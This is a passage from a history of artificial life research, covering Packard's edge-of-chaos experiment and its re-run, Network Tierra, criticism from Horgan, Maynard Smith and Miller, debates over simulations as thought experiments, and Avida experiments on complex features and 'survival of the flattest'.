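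A rule for such cells has 2⁷ = 128 entries, so Packard could write it as a string of 128 bits. He used a genetic algorithm, a program that scores a population of candidate solutions, discards the worst and replaces them with mutated and recombined versions of the rest. He started with rules spread evenly over all values of lambda. After 100 generations the rules had clustered around 0.25 and 0.80, close to where he had located the borders between order and chaos. There are two borders because swapping the 0s and 1s turns a low-lambda rule into a high-lambda one. He concluded that when evolution has to produce complex computation, it tends to select rules near the transition.

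Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, found a problem with this before running anything. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should too, which puts lambda near 0.5. If lambda is lower, more neighbourhoods lead to 0 than to 1, and the rule will reduce the number of 1s on some rings where 1s are the majority. If 0s become the majority, the ring ends up all 0, which is the wrong answer. The further lambda is from 0.5, the more rings the rule gets wrong. The best rule they knew of, which three other researchers had designed by hand for a different purpose, has a lambda of exactly 0.5. That is the middle of the supposedly chaotic region, but the rule does not behave chaotically.

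They then repeated the experiment, running the algorithm 30 times with populations of 100 rules on rings of 149 cells and testing every rule on 300 new starting patterns in each generation. After 100 generations, the rules' lambda values had clustered on either side of 0.5. The lowest lambda among the 3,000 final rules was about 0.33, so none was at Packard's lower peak.

In a later review, *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata* (1998), the group attributed Packard's different result to an artefact of his genetic algorithm. They had not been able to obtain all his settings, including the exact population size and mutation rate, so they used their own values, though varying these slightly made no real difference. The group also took precautions against bias in their own work, where it could easily get in. If 51 per cent of the test rings have a majority of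 1s, a useless rule that turns everything to 1 scores 51 per cent, while one that turns everything to 0 scores 49. Nearly all rules in the first generation score about 50, so this small advantage decides which survive, and the bias can last for many generations.

The re-run removed the only experimental evidence that tied evolution to the edge of chaos, and the much larger claim about living things had otherwise rested mostly on analogy. It did not show that life has nothing to do with the edge of chaos. Mitchell and colleagues said explicitly that a task whose symmetry fixes lambda is a poor test of the general idea. Langton had claimed only that lambda predicts average behaviour, and only when the space of possible rules is large enough. His averages had not shown the abrupt change that defines a phase transition, though he and William Wootters found one in the limit of infinitely many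 states.

### Tierra on the Internet

At the fourth artificial life conference, in the summer of 1994, Ray proposed two nature reserves. One would protect rain forest in Costa Rica. The other would house digital organisms on computers around the world, using the machines' spare processing time. *A Proposal to Create Two Biodiversity Reserves* describes the aim of the digital reserve as an "analog to the Cambrian explosion". Ray hoped the extra room would restart the evolution that had levelled off in Tierra.

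Slack (1994) presented the plan to Wired readers in *Revolution in A-Life Evolution*. The organisms would live in a virtual network inside the real one so that they could not escape, and anybody could join by donating processor time. Engineers would catch the useful organisms and "domesticate" them into products for sale, probably for tasks like pattern recognition.

More than three years passed before the main run began. In tests on a local network in 1996, over 90 per cent of the organisms that tried to migrate got lost, and natural selection quickly favoured those that did not migrate. The seed organism had ten "cells", ten threads of the same program running at once. Two did the copying, and the other eight compared conditions on different machines, such as processor speed and crowding, and picked a destination for the offspring. In the test runs evolution always eliminated these sensory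 cells, and the organisms became simpler.

Ray's programmer, Joseph Hart, then found bugs in the sensory code, and a new run started on 150 computers on 3 November 1997. Three weeks later Sandra Blakeslee, in *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment* (1997), told readers of The New York Times that the organisms were undergoing "sophisticated mutations", though further down she described the gains in complexity as modest. In three cases an organism had duplicated a gene, and the two copies, each used in a different kind of cell, had begun to diverge. This was a worthwhile result, because many biologists think that complex animals acquired new genes in this way. Ray said that he had met his first goal, getting many-celled organisms to survive free evolution. Blakeslee wrote that it was too soon to judge his second goal, the digital Cambrian explosion.

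Network Tierra did not deliver what Wired had promised in 1994, and most people who had heard of the project had heard that promise. According to Grow (2021), a magazine published by a biotechnology company, the project faltered because the organisms reproduced so fast that the bandwidth became extremely expensive. Ray and Hart (1999) reported in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms* that the organisms had evolved a variety of ways to forage for processor time on the network. By the standards of ordinary research, the project did achieve something, since at least one kind of specialisation between cells survived evolution.

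### Horgan's article

In June 1995 Scientific American, which had previously covered the Santa Fe Institute favourably, printed a long, sceptical article about it. *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995) covered complex systems research in general and treated artificial life as a branch of it. The most damaging criticism came from insiders. Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist who had helped found the institute and still sat on its board, told Horgan, "There has been tremendous hype." Cowan found some of the work there important but complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers notice that a simulation resembles something in nature and immediately treat it as a decent model of that thing. He said the resemblance was usually accidental.

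The economist Brian Arthur, also at the institute, blamed the press, saying, "Ninety percent of it came from journalists." He gave no count to back this up, and the quotations above only partly support him. Writers did present predictions as accomplished facts. But Langton himself spoke of "real life", and he had written in the first issue of the field's journal, in 1994, that artificial life would "ultimately reach beyond biology" into a realm that did not yet have a name. Arthur himself went on to wonder, in talking to Horgan, what Darwin might have discovered with a computer.

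Horgan himself argued that the whole field rested on a bad inference, that because simple rules can produce complicated patterns in a computer, simple rules must lie behind the complicated patterns in the world. He thought a 1994 paper in Science by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had refuted this by showing that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. The paper supports him less than he thought, because its point applies equally to models that scientists rely on every day, and an unverifiable model can still be better or worse supported by observation. Cowan's version of the complaint is stronger because it concerns what people did with their models, which was to stop once the models resembled the world.

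Mitchell told Horgan that the definition of the edge of chaos was "a moving target" because its proponents kept changing it in response to criticism.

### Did publicity cost posts, grants or trust?

There is little evidence about whether the publicity lost researchers jobs or grants. No count seems to have been published, and the individual cases don't suggest that it did. Ray was up for tenure in biology at Delaware when he dropped rain forest ecology for Tierra. He then became one of the most publicised people in the field, moved in 1993 to a research laboratory in Kyoto that supported the network experiment, and in 1998 took a tenured professorship in zoology at the University of Oklahoma. But his is only one career, and an unusually successful one, and the press would probably not have reported it if a hiring committee had quietly passed over a young researcher.

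Horgan reports that about half of the Santa Fe Institute's $5 million budget for 1995 came from the federal government and the rest from private benefactors. He also reports that researchers who debated dropping the word "complexity" as meaningless always kept it for its public-relations value, which suggests that they expected attention to bring in money. Showing whether the attention later drove funders away would take grant records from several years, because a single year's budget can't show a loss.

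The evidence about trust is better, though it comes from a few individuals. Cowan and Mitchell, both insiders, were plainly irritated. Stuart Kauffman, who had spoken at the first two workshops, told Horgan that at some point he could no longer tell where talk about the world ended and "really neat computer games and art forms and toys" began. Outsiders mostly objected to other things. Robert May, an Oxford theoretical ecologist, told the Daily Telegraph (1993) that he found Ray's work stimulating but wondered whether Ray had inadvertently built the conclusions into the program. Ray replied that he was not clever enough to have built in such a rich ecology. Hayles reports that scientists commonly responded to the field by asking what good it was, and that its own researchers joked about "a solution in search of a problem". None of these people needed a magazine article to reach their view,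 and even John Maynard Smith made his remark to Horgan about "fact-free science" after two week-long visits to Santa Fe.

Publicity may still have made such doubts worse by raising the standard against which people judged modest results. That is plausible for Network Tierra, but it is an inference. The sources do document a smaller harm, that corrections spread more slowly than claims. In a comment printed with Langton (1996), *A Dynamical Pattern*, three years after the re-run of Packard's experiment, the computer designer Danny Hillis still told general readers that Langton was "onto a good idea" in placing life "right at the edge of chaos".

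## The biologists' objection that artificial life had no facts

The phrase "fact-free science" comes from John Maynard Smith, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Sussex. He had brought game theory into the study of evolution, so he had nothing against abstract models. He also taught Stuart Kauffman, took an early interest in the Santa Fe Institute and twice spent a week there.

Three versions of his complaint appeared in print in the first half of 1995, not all with the same target. The institute's Bulletin for that spring described a public debate between Maynard Smith and Kauffman, who spoke of each other with affection. Brian Harper (1996), an engineer at Ohio State University, copied part of the account into a mailing-list discussion. Towards the end of question time, Maynard Smith said that he could spend a week at Santa Fe "and not hear a single fact". Kauffman replied, "Now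 that's a fact!", and everyone laughed. The Bulletin presented Maynard Smith's remark as a complaint about much of complexity theory.

Maynard Smith used the phrase in a book review in The New York Review of Books of 2 March 1995. He wrote of "complex systems dynamics" that "its devotees are practicing fact-free science", and explained that for them a fact was at best something a simulation had produced, and rarely anything about the world. He did not mention artificial life.

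In June, Horgan reported Maynard Smith's conclusion that artificial life was "basically a fact-free science". The quotation starts at "basically", so the words "artificial life" are Horgan's. Horgan regarded the field as a branch of complex systems research and may have applied the remark to the branch he was discussing. That was not unreasonable, since Maynard Smith's review lists "life at the edge of chaos", Langton's subject, among the ideas he had in mind. But the review does not discuss programs like Tierra, and Maynard Smith accepted that biologists need simulations for models too complicated to solve on paper.

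He wanted a model to explain some observation. He began to take W. D. Hamilton's theory of animal societies seriously when he saw that female bees, ants and wasps are more closely related to their sisters than to their daughters. He devised his own game theory to explain ritualised fights between animals, but did not trust it until he found that it also explained peculiar sex ratios. He could not tell what observations the complexity researchers were trying to explain.

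He also described a case in which he had trusted a model himself. In 1952 Alan Turing showed that a uniform mixture of chemicals that react and spread can settle into a standing wave with evenly spaced peaks. This might explain repeated structures such as petals or the segments of a millipede, and Maynard Smith wrote several papers using the idea. Decades later, geneticists published pictures of a fruit fly's egg in which a gene was active in seven regular stripes. He was delighted, because he had even predicted the number seven. But the egg turned out to produce each stripe in a different way, whereas in Turing's model the same chemical would produce them all. The model had the right pattern but the wrong mechanism, and nobody could have discovered that without studying flies.

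### Miller's six rules

Geoffrey Miller, also at Sussex, had made a fuller case a month before the review. In *Artificial Life as Theoretical Biology* (1995), he told his colleagues in the field that most of their work was "theoretical biology done badly ... so far".

Miller blamed the influence of computer science. Natural scientists study things that existed before the science did, such as stars, proteins and animal behaviour, so they learn to observe, experiment and use statistics. Computer scientists study computation in machines that they design, so they learn to build things and debug them. Miller admitted that this comparison was crude and partly a joke, but he was serious that people trained to build things want to produce an impressive "masterpiece". He thought a masterpiece was almost always useless as a scientific model, because it needs too much preparation of the input and too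 generous a reading of the output, and contains too many hidden assumptions.

According to Miller, artificial intelligence in the 1960s, cognitive science in the 1970s and neural networks in the 1980s had all gone through the same cycle of early results, wild promises, large grants and stagnation. He warned that unless artificial life researchers were very careful, their field would become "a historical curiosity in short order", having wasted millions that a few bright evolutionary biologists and psychologists could have spent better. Miller worked on the evolution of the mind, so he was not a neutral judge of where the money should go. Neural networks also turned out to be a poor example, because most of today's AI is built on them, although he was judging them as psychology and not as engineering.

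Miller then gave six rules for doing better:

1. Start from a problem that biologists know about and have not solved. This is harder than it sounds, because any topic in a popular book has probably had a hundred papers written about it. One place to look is among forgotten questions. James Mark Baldwin suggested in 1896 that learning helps evolution along, for example, and simulations had recently confirmed that it can.
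2. Work with biologists who have already studied the problem. A programmer can offer them technical skill and a useful ignorance that forces them to spell out their assumptions. A later example comes from linguistics, where a group of linguists and computer scientists in Edinburgh worked together on the evolution of language. Wheeler, Bullock and colleagues (2002), in *The View From Elsewhere*, single it out for doing work that mainstream linguists might care about.
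3. Read the biology first. Miller told anyone planning to simulate how evolution produces novelties to begin with the classic work, from George Romanes in 1897 to Ernst Mayr in 1960.
4. Extend an existing model, so that biologists can compare the results with what they already have. To keep their equations solvable, population geneticists usually assume infinite populations and random mating, and a simulation can drop these assumptions one at a time. Robert Collins and David Jefferson had used this strategy to model runaway sexual selection, in which a male ornament and the female taste for it drive each other to extremes.
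5. Experiment on the simulation by changing one condition and measuring the effect. Too many researchers, Miller complained, spent months writing a program and only afterwards wondered what to do with it. Someone who has evolved pursuers and evaders, for instance, can make late generations compete against early ones.
6. Publish in biology journals. Miller called the field's own journals "cozy playgrounds", where ideas could grow stronger before facing journals such as *Evolution* or *American Naturalist*. The developers of Avida, a successor to Tierra, later went to biologists in this way.

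Miller thought simulations of evolution would probably become the most important tool for understanding evolution since Darwin. But anyone who followed all six rules would be doing evolutionary biology, and Miller hoped biologists would eventually absorb artificial life completely.

For the same reason, he thought it didn't matter whether programs could be alive. He imagined a Ms Goodmaths, who writes equations for how gene frequencies change, and a Mr Badmaths, who writes a program that copies genes in a computer's memory. If both models are good, they give the same answer, whether or not Mr Badmaths's genes are alive. The program is worth writing only if it handles something too complicated for her equations.

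This is convincing for questions about how evolution works, but it doesn't answer Langton, who needed programs to be alive so that they could serve as a second example of life. Miller conceded that public interest and research funding depended heavily on the strong position, which gave researchers a reason to keep defending it even if it didn't help biology.

### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

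Horgan had also relied on Oreskes and colleagues, who argued in 1994 that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, meaning prove it true. People can prove statements in a closed system such as arithmetic, where the premises include everything that matters. Natural systems are open, and scientists' knowledge of them is always partial, so a model may leave out something important. Matching observations doesn't prove a model true either, because a wrong model can produce the right output, as Turing's did for the fly. Oreskes and colleagues compared a model to a novel, which may "ring true" although readers cannot tell how much of it the author took from life.

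They were writing about models in the earth sciences, such as models of groundwater, not artificial life in particular. Other fields also simulate what they cannot experiment on. Heng (2014), in *Scientific Proof in the Age of Simulations*, points out that astronomers cannot rearrange the objects they study, and that simulation has become one of their main methods.

Models do differ, however, in how much well-tested theory they rest on, and artificial life does badly here. Bullock's *Levins and the Lure of Artificial Worlds* arranges models from "secure" to "insecure" on this basis. A program that works out whether a rug will fit in a room is at the secure end. It uses geometry that nobody disputes, so people would call its output a calculation. A program that predicted whether the rug would *look* right there would be much less secure, because there is no agreed theory of taste. Climate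 models are fairly secure because they use well-tested equations for the flow of fluids, and models of nervous systems are less so. Bullock, who works in artificial life himself, writes that the field "deliberately courts insecurity" by studying life as it could be.

Artificial life models are also harder to check against observations than climate models. Climate modellers have temperature records, but if someone offers Tierra as a sample of possible life, there is no other sample to compare it with. How well the evidence supports a model is therefore a more serious problem for artificial life than the impossibility of proving the model true. Bullock answers that insecure models are not worse, since they help to develop the theory that later models will rely on. That is a good defence of using them to find hypotheses, but it gives no reason to treat their results as evidence.

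### Simulations as opaque thought experiments

Di Paolo, Noble and Bullock (2000), in *Simulation models as opaque thought experiments*, argued that if a simulation is not a source of facts, it can still be a kind of thought experiment. In an ordinary thought experiment, such as Galileo's about falling bodies, someone imagines a situation and works out what must follow, without making any new observation. The results of a simulation also follow from its assumptions, but no one can see how just by thinking about them, which is why the paper calls simulations opaque. Researchers have to investigate the program systematically, much as they would something in nature, before they can explain what it did.

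In a later paper, Bullock explains where the opacity comes from. A theorist who solves a set of equations might learn that a strategy is stable whenever *a* is smaller than *b*, and she knows what *a* and *b* stand for because she put them in the equations. A programmer who simulates the same situation gets a mass of data from many runs and still has to find the relationship between *a* and *b*. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg called this the law of "uphill analysis and downhill invention".

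Packard's work on the edge of chaos shows what goes wrong when people stop too early. His result followed from the program he had written, but nobody knew why until Mitchell and colleagues re-ran the experiment and pointed to a quirk of his genetic algorithm.

On this account, Maynard Smith was right that the output of a simulation is not a fact about the world. Di Paolo and colleagues agreed, because programmers build their own untested assumptions into their programs. But Maynard Smith's equations for animal fights were not facts about the world either, and he valued them because they explained facts that were. Defending simulations as opaque thought experiments gives them the same standing as his equations, so researchers must also say what their simulations explain.

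Mark Bedau claimed more than this. In *Three Illustrations of Artificial Life's Working Hypothesis* (1995), he took it as the field's working assumption that simple computer models can capture the essential nature of processes like adaptation and evolution. In *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life* (1998), he recommended "computational thought experiments" to philosophers as a new method. For example, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had asked whether evolution would produce similar creatures if it started again from the beginning, and thought it would not. Bedau proposed building a suitable simulation and running it many times to see.

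Silverman and Bullock, in *Empiricism in Artificial Life* (2004), compare this proposal with a story told by the complexity scientist John Casti. After an underdog won the Super Bowl, Casti wanted to know whether the team had just been lucky. He replayed the match many times in a computer football game, and when the same team won more often than not, he concluded that it hadn't. But the programmers may have adjusted the game to match real results, perhaps including that one, so he may have discovered only their opinion of the two teams. Bedau's simulation would run the same risk, because its programmer would first have to decide which properties of evolution are essential.

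Silverman and Bullock don't think artificiality alone is the problem. Psychologists use magnetic pulses to briefly disable a small part of a healthy person's brain, and treat the result as evidence about brain damage. Other scientists accept this, with some reservations, because the experiment begins with a real brain. Artificial life researchers begin with an unprogrammed computer, so everything lifelike about the system comes from the programming. Silverman and Bullock conclude that the field would need a theory of life before its programs could supply new data about life, which leads back to Rennard's deadlock.

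### Sterelny's criticism and the Prague workshop

Wheeler and colleagues' report came out of a workshop in Prague in September 2001, where eight researchers discussed how the field looked to people in neighbouring subjects. Bedau used his part to answer the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who had been surprised to see artificial life revive "a quaintly old-fashioned project: defining life". Sterelny asked why anyone supposed that biology needed a definition, and doubted that people could learn much about the general nature of life from such abstract programs.

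Bedau replied that analysing the concept of life was a job for anthropologists, since the concept varies between cultures. He said scientists should ask why certain features, such as complex adaptive organisation and a distinctive set of large molecules, occur together in nature. He thought this required simulations because ideas about complex systems often sound plausible until somebody tries to make them precise enough to simulate.

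This is a good answer to Sterelny's question about definitions, since biologists could investigate why the features go together without agreeing on a definition. It is a much weaker answer to the objection about abstractness. Bedau admitted that it is hard to connect the behaviour of these programs with that of natural organisms, and that nobody knew whether unifying principles exist. A simulation can show that a proposed explanation is coherent, but biologists would still need facts about organisms to find out whether it is the right one for life on Earth.

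Michael Wheeler, a philosopher who helped to organise the workshop, disagreed with Bedau about whether simulations are thought experiments. He argued that if a model is a thought experiment because it deals with what is possible, then so are many ordinary mathematical models in biology, including Alan Grafen's models of why costly signals can be honest. Wheeler preferred to keep the term for experiments carried out in the imagination. He saw simulations as close relatives of mathematical models, useful because they can do without some unrealistic assumptions. His practical advice would have been much the same as Miller's fourth rule.

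Bedau also predicted that philosophers would soon take up simulation. Nearly twenty years later, Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021) were still arguing in *The computational philosophy* that philosophers should do so.

Several speakers in Prague criticised what the field did in practice. Jason Noble had found no sign of artificial life in introductory linguistics courses and textbooks, despite years of simulations of how communication evolves. He thought this was partly because the simulations explained how speakers and hearers come to share signals at all, which linguists took for granted. But he also complained that people who could program often knew too little about language. Philip Husbands recalled that some biologists had seen the field's researchers as "meddlers" who expected to solve the fundamental problems of biology with laptops and enthusiasm before moving on to something else.

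Anil Seth compared artificial life with ecology. By the late 1980s, ecologists had begun to simulate individual animals instead of calculating population averages, and some hoped that this would unify their subject. About ten years later, the ecologist Volker Grimm found that the models were hard to build, explain and understand. They had so many adjustable settings that a modeller could get almost any result. These were trained ecologists with plenty of field data, so ignorance of biology cannot fully explain artificial life's troubles, and some of them come from the method itself.

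If everyone in artificial life had followed Miller's rules, most of Maynard Smith's complaint would have disappeared, because every project would have begun with something to explain, and so would much of Noble's and Husbands's. These were objections to how people did the research. Maynard Smith also objected to the idea that complex dynamics can produce the structures of living things without selection having to build each detail, but he thought observation would have to decide whether it was true. Silverman and Bullock's objection and Sterelny's doubt about abstractness would remain, because careful method cannot turn a program into a second example of life. Both are objections to the idea of a general theory of life based on programs, which was Langton's main reason for starting the field.

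Following the rules would also have left little reason for a separate field, and by the last session in Prague this had become the main topic. Many participants agreed that artificial life was less a discipline than a place to try out techniques that their own subjects neglected. Some concluded that it should improve those techniques and then dissolve into biology, neuroscience and the rest. Husbands had described a precedent, the Ratio Club. This was a London dining club whose members, including Turing, met from 1949 to 1953 to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Nearly all of them still considered themselves physiologists, engineers or mathematicians, and took the ideas back to their own work. Others in Prague answered that strong artificial life gave the field its own subject, the creation of new forms of life, but only people who already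 accepted the strong position could use that answer.

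## Avida: evolution experiments meant to persuade biologists

The group behind Avida came closer than anyone else to following Miller's rules for artificial life research that biologists would take seriously. In Avida, as in Ray's Tierra, small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for processor time, but Avida's developers designed it for controlled experiments.

Christoph Adami, a physicist, arrived at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in 1992 on a fellowship that left him free for three years to "think of something". O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, reports that Adami credited Ray with proving that computer programs can evolve, and next wanted to build an experimental system like Richard Lenski's bacteria.

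Lenski, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, grows populations of *E. coli* in a constant environment and watches them adapt. By 2003 he had followed them for more than 30,000 generations and could trace some of their improvements to particular mutations. To use programs in the same way, Adami needed to know exactly what his system did when nobody interfered with it. His students soon had a test version, but for about five years the programs would sometimes evolve strangely overnight, and the team would discover a bug was the cause in the morning.

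### What Adami changed from Tierra

In the first paper on Avida, *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"* (1994), Adami and Brown changed where organisms live and what they compete for.

Tierra's reaper worked through a single queue for the whole soup, so a birth anywhere could cause a death anywhere else. In Avida, each organism occupies one cell of a grid whose edges wrap around, and a newborn replaces a neighbour, so a successful mutant has to spread from cell to cell. These local interactions made it easier to divide a population among several processors. Adami and Brown also thought that Tierra's arrangement reduced diversity, because one good genotype could quickly drive out all the others and leave a uniform population that got stuck.

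To check this, they measured how long genotypes lasted in each system. In both, the share of genotypes that survive for a time *t* falls roughly as *t*⁻ᴰ, up to a cut-off. *D* was at least 1.6 in Tierra and about 1.14 in Avida, so long-lived genotypes were relatively more common in Avida. They took this as a sign of greater diversity, though it is indirect.

The other change let the experimenter choose tasks and reward them with extra processor time. The first task was to add two whole numbers. An organism normally got 30 units of time per turn. It received 7 more for each number it read or wrote, up to three of each, 30 for repeating a number unchanged and 100 for a correct sum. At first the organisms could only copy themselves. In 640 runs, larger populations learned to add more reliably. At very high mutation rates learning failed, because errors built up faster than selection could remove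 them.

This differs greatly from Tierra. Adami's organisms still copied themselves, but he brought back a score set by the programmer, which Ray had largely done without. The score gave him an experiment with a known target that he could repeat as often as he liked.

He also gave up Tierra's most interesting feature, its parasites. Avida's organisms at first did little to each other except compete for space. In *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life*, Adami defends this as caution, since he saw no point in studying many interacting species before he fully understood one population in one uniform environment. According to ISAL, the field's international society, Luis Zaman later deliberately added parasites that infect any host performing the same task as they do and usually take 80 per cent of the host's energy. The hosts became more diverse and more complex.

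### How an Avida organism works

An Avida organism's genome is a circular sequence of instructions, each drawn from a set of 26 in the version that Lenski and Adami used for their best-known experiment. A virtual processor with three 32-bit registers carries out the instructions in order unless one makes it jump. The organism copies its genome one instruction at a time and then divides. The offspring goes into one of the eight neighbouring cells or the parent's own, and any organism already there dies.

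When a genome is copied, each instruction has a 0.0025 chance of changing into another one, and the genome has a 0.05 chance of gaining an instruction and a 0.05 chance of losing one. A genome of 50 instructions therefore gets an average of 0.225 mutations per copy (50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05).

An organism's share of processor time is proportional to the length of its genome and to the rewards it has earned by performing logic functions. Scaling by length makes up for the extra work of copying a long genome. To earn a reward, an organism must read in strings of bits, perform the function on them and write out an answer with all 32 bits correct. It can earn each reward only once in its life.

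Only one of the 26 instructions does any logic. It is called nand, for "not and", and it returns 0 where both inputs have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. From 1100 and 1010 it makes 0111. An organism has to build every other function out of nands. The hardest one that earns a reward is EQU ("equals"), which returns 1 wherever the inputs agree, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The shortest method takes five nands:

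1. Combine the two inputs.
2. Combine that result with the first input.
3. Combine the result of step 1 with the second input.
4. Combine the results of steps 2 and 3. This gives XOR, which has a 1 wherever the inputs differ.
5. Combine XOR with itself, which reverses every bit and gives EQU.

The organism must also keep the intermediate results in the right registers. The shortest program for EQU that Lenski's team could write had 19 instructions, and it could not copy itself.

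The reward for a function multiplies the organism's processor time by 2ⁿ, where *n* is the smallest number of nands that will produce it:

| Function | Gives 1 where | Fewest nands | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | one input is 1 or the other is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
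| AND_N | one input is 1 and the other is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs agree | 5 | 32 |

The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵ (about 33.5 million) times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

### The 2003 experiment

Darwin thought that an organ as complicated as the eye must have evolved through many intermediate stages, some of which had other uses. Biologists have plenty of evidence for this but cannot give a complete history of any such organ, because most of the intermediate forms are extinct. Supporters of intelligent design claim that some complex features could not have evolved from their parts.

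In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Nature, May 2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues followed the whole history of such a feature, EQU, in Avida, which Charles Ofria had helped to design as a student at Caltech. Each population started with 3,600 identical organisms, which filled the grid. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. Each run lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's rate of replication. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations.

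The team then examined one of these populations in detail. Between the ancestor and the first organism that performed EQU, there were 111 steps at which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. Forty-five of them raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful ones lowered fitness by less than 3 per cent, but two cut it by more than half. One of these two damaged copying, and the next mutation repaired the damage.

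The other was step 110, which destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND. Only two organisms ever had this genotype, and the mutation that produced EQU arose in a descendant of theirs at the next step. The harmful mutation might have contributed nothing to EQU and spread only because the beneficial one followed it. To test this, the team reversed the mutation from step 110 in the first organism that could perform EQU. The organism could no longer perform EQU, so the harmful mutation had been necessary.

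That organism had 60 instructions and needed 35 of them for EQU, since replacing any one of the 35 with a blank destroyed the function. A single mutation had produced EQU because the other 34 were already there. Twenty-two of the 35 were also needed for simpler functions. This is a good answer to the claim that a feature cannot have evolved bit by bit if it fails when any part is missing.

The 23 successful populations evolved EQU by different routes, taking between 51 and 721 steps. The parent of the first organism to perform EQU could already perform at least four, and typically seven, of the eight simpler functions, but no single function was present in every case. In five populations, the step just before EQU was harmful, and in three of those EQU depended on that step.

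Lenski and colleagues next withheld the reward for one simpler function (8 environments) or two (28), and ran ten populations in each of the 36 environments. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations, or 34 per cent, compared with 46 per cent when every function earned a reward. The difference could be due to chance. EQU evolved at least once in every environment, so no single simpler function or pair of them was essential.

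In the control experiment, only EQU earned a reward. None of the 50 populations evolved it, although on average they tried more genotypes than the populations rewarded for everything (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Both numbers are tiny fractions of the 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to say that they had "stacked the deck" by making the simpler functions useful. They answered that Darwin's theory requires this, and the control supports them. The experiment shows that natural selection can build a complex feature if useful intermediates are available, sometimes by way of a harmful mutation. It cannot show that useful intermediates were available to the ancestors of animals with eyes. The team also chose the reward scale. They varied which functions were rewarded but did not try a flatter scale, so the result of 23 out of 50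 does not show how likely complex features are in nature.

### Comparing the programs with organisms

Lenski's first work with Avida was more closely linked to bacteria. Some influential theory held that harmful mutations tend to worsen each other's effects. One of his *E. coli* experiments had found no such general tendency, and he wanted to know whether the same was true of digital organisms.

Lenski, Ofria, Travis Collier and Adami published the result in Nature as *Genome complexity, robustness and genetic interactions in digital organisms* (1999). They evolved simple organisms by selecting only for fast copying, and complex ones by also rewarding mathematical operations. Then they introduced millions of mutations, singly and in combination, and measured the fitness of each mutant. If two mutations act independently, and one reduces fitness to 0.9 of its former value and the other to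 0.8, together they should reduce it to 0.72. Mutations often interacted, and fitness was usually higher than this rule predicts, especially in the complex organisms. Single mutations also reduced the complex organisms' fitness less on average.

Biologists had already seen frequent interactions of this kind in bacteria, fungi and fruit flies. Avida's agreement with those findings was evidence that such interactions are a general feature of genetic systems, which was what Lenski wanted to know, but it did not show biologists a new effect.

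The next result did come from digital organisms first. Claus Wilke, a postdoctoral researcher at Caltech, worked on it with Adami, Ofria, Lenski and an undergraduate, Jia Lan Wang. Caltech announced it in 2001 as "survival of the flattest". At high mutation rates, a genotype that copies itself slowly can outcompete a faster one if mutations harm it less.

A simple case shows why. Suppose a fast genotype copies itself 1.5 times as quickly as a slow one, but every mutation kills the fast one's offspring, while only half of all mutations kill the slow one's. With an average of *U* new mutations per copy, a fraction e⁻ᵁ of the fast genotype's offspring survive, and a fraction e^(−U/2) of the slow genotype's. Their growth rates are then proportional to 1.5e⁻ᵁ and e^(−U/2), so the slow genotype wins once *U* is greater than 2 ln 1.5, or about 0.81. Biologists often picture fitness as height in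 a landscape of genotypes. The fast genotype sits on a high, narrow peak and the slow one on a lower, flatter peak, where a mutation is less likely to cause a steep drop in fitness.

Wilke's team took 40 ancestors and started two populations from each, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the genotype that came to dominate at the low rate copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one that came to dominate at the high rate. The team then had the two genotypes in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. In every pair, the slower genotype won once the rate was high enough.

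Biologists then looked for the effect in pathogens of plants and animals. *On the possible role of robustness in the evolution of infectious diseases* describes an experiment with viroids, short strands of RNA that infect plants and carry no genes for proteins. A fast-growing but fragile species beat a slow, robust one under normal conditions, but lost to it when the researchers exposed the plants to ultraviolet light, which causes mutations.

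Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007), in *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, did a more thorough test with two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus, an RNA virus. One population replicated faster and the other was more robust. When both accumulated mutations with little natural selection, a harmful mutation reduced fitness by about 44 per cent on average in the fast population and about 6 per cent in the robust one. In direct competition the fast population won. When the researchers added a drug that causes mutations, the robust population did better as the dose rose and won above about 30 micrograms per millilitre. A second drug also shifted the competition in its favour. After treatment with the first drug, the robust virus still carried more mutations than the fast one, so it is unlikely to have won simply by keeping the drug out of its genome.

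The name "survival of the flattest" has caused some confusion. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest, and natural selection* points out that the flattest genotype at a high mutation rate is also the fittest, because fitness includes robustness as well as speed. The practical consequences are also uncertain. Doctors might treat a viral infection by raising the virus's mutation rate until it dies out, and Sanjuán and colleagues warned that robust viruses could resist this. The model in *Does Mutational Robustness Inhibit Extinction by Lethal Mutagenesis in Viral Populations?* suggests that a large enough increase would still work, because the virus cannot evolve enough robustness to withstand it.

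Medical researchers have nevertheless taken up the idea. Gregori, Colomer-Castell and colleagues (2024), in *In-Host Flat-like Quasispecies*, sequenced hepatitis E virus from two patients whom repeated treatment with ribavirin, a drug that causes mutations, had not cured. They found many rare variants and no dominant one. They called such populations "flat-like" and credited the concept to work with digital organisms.

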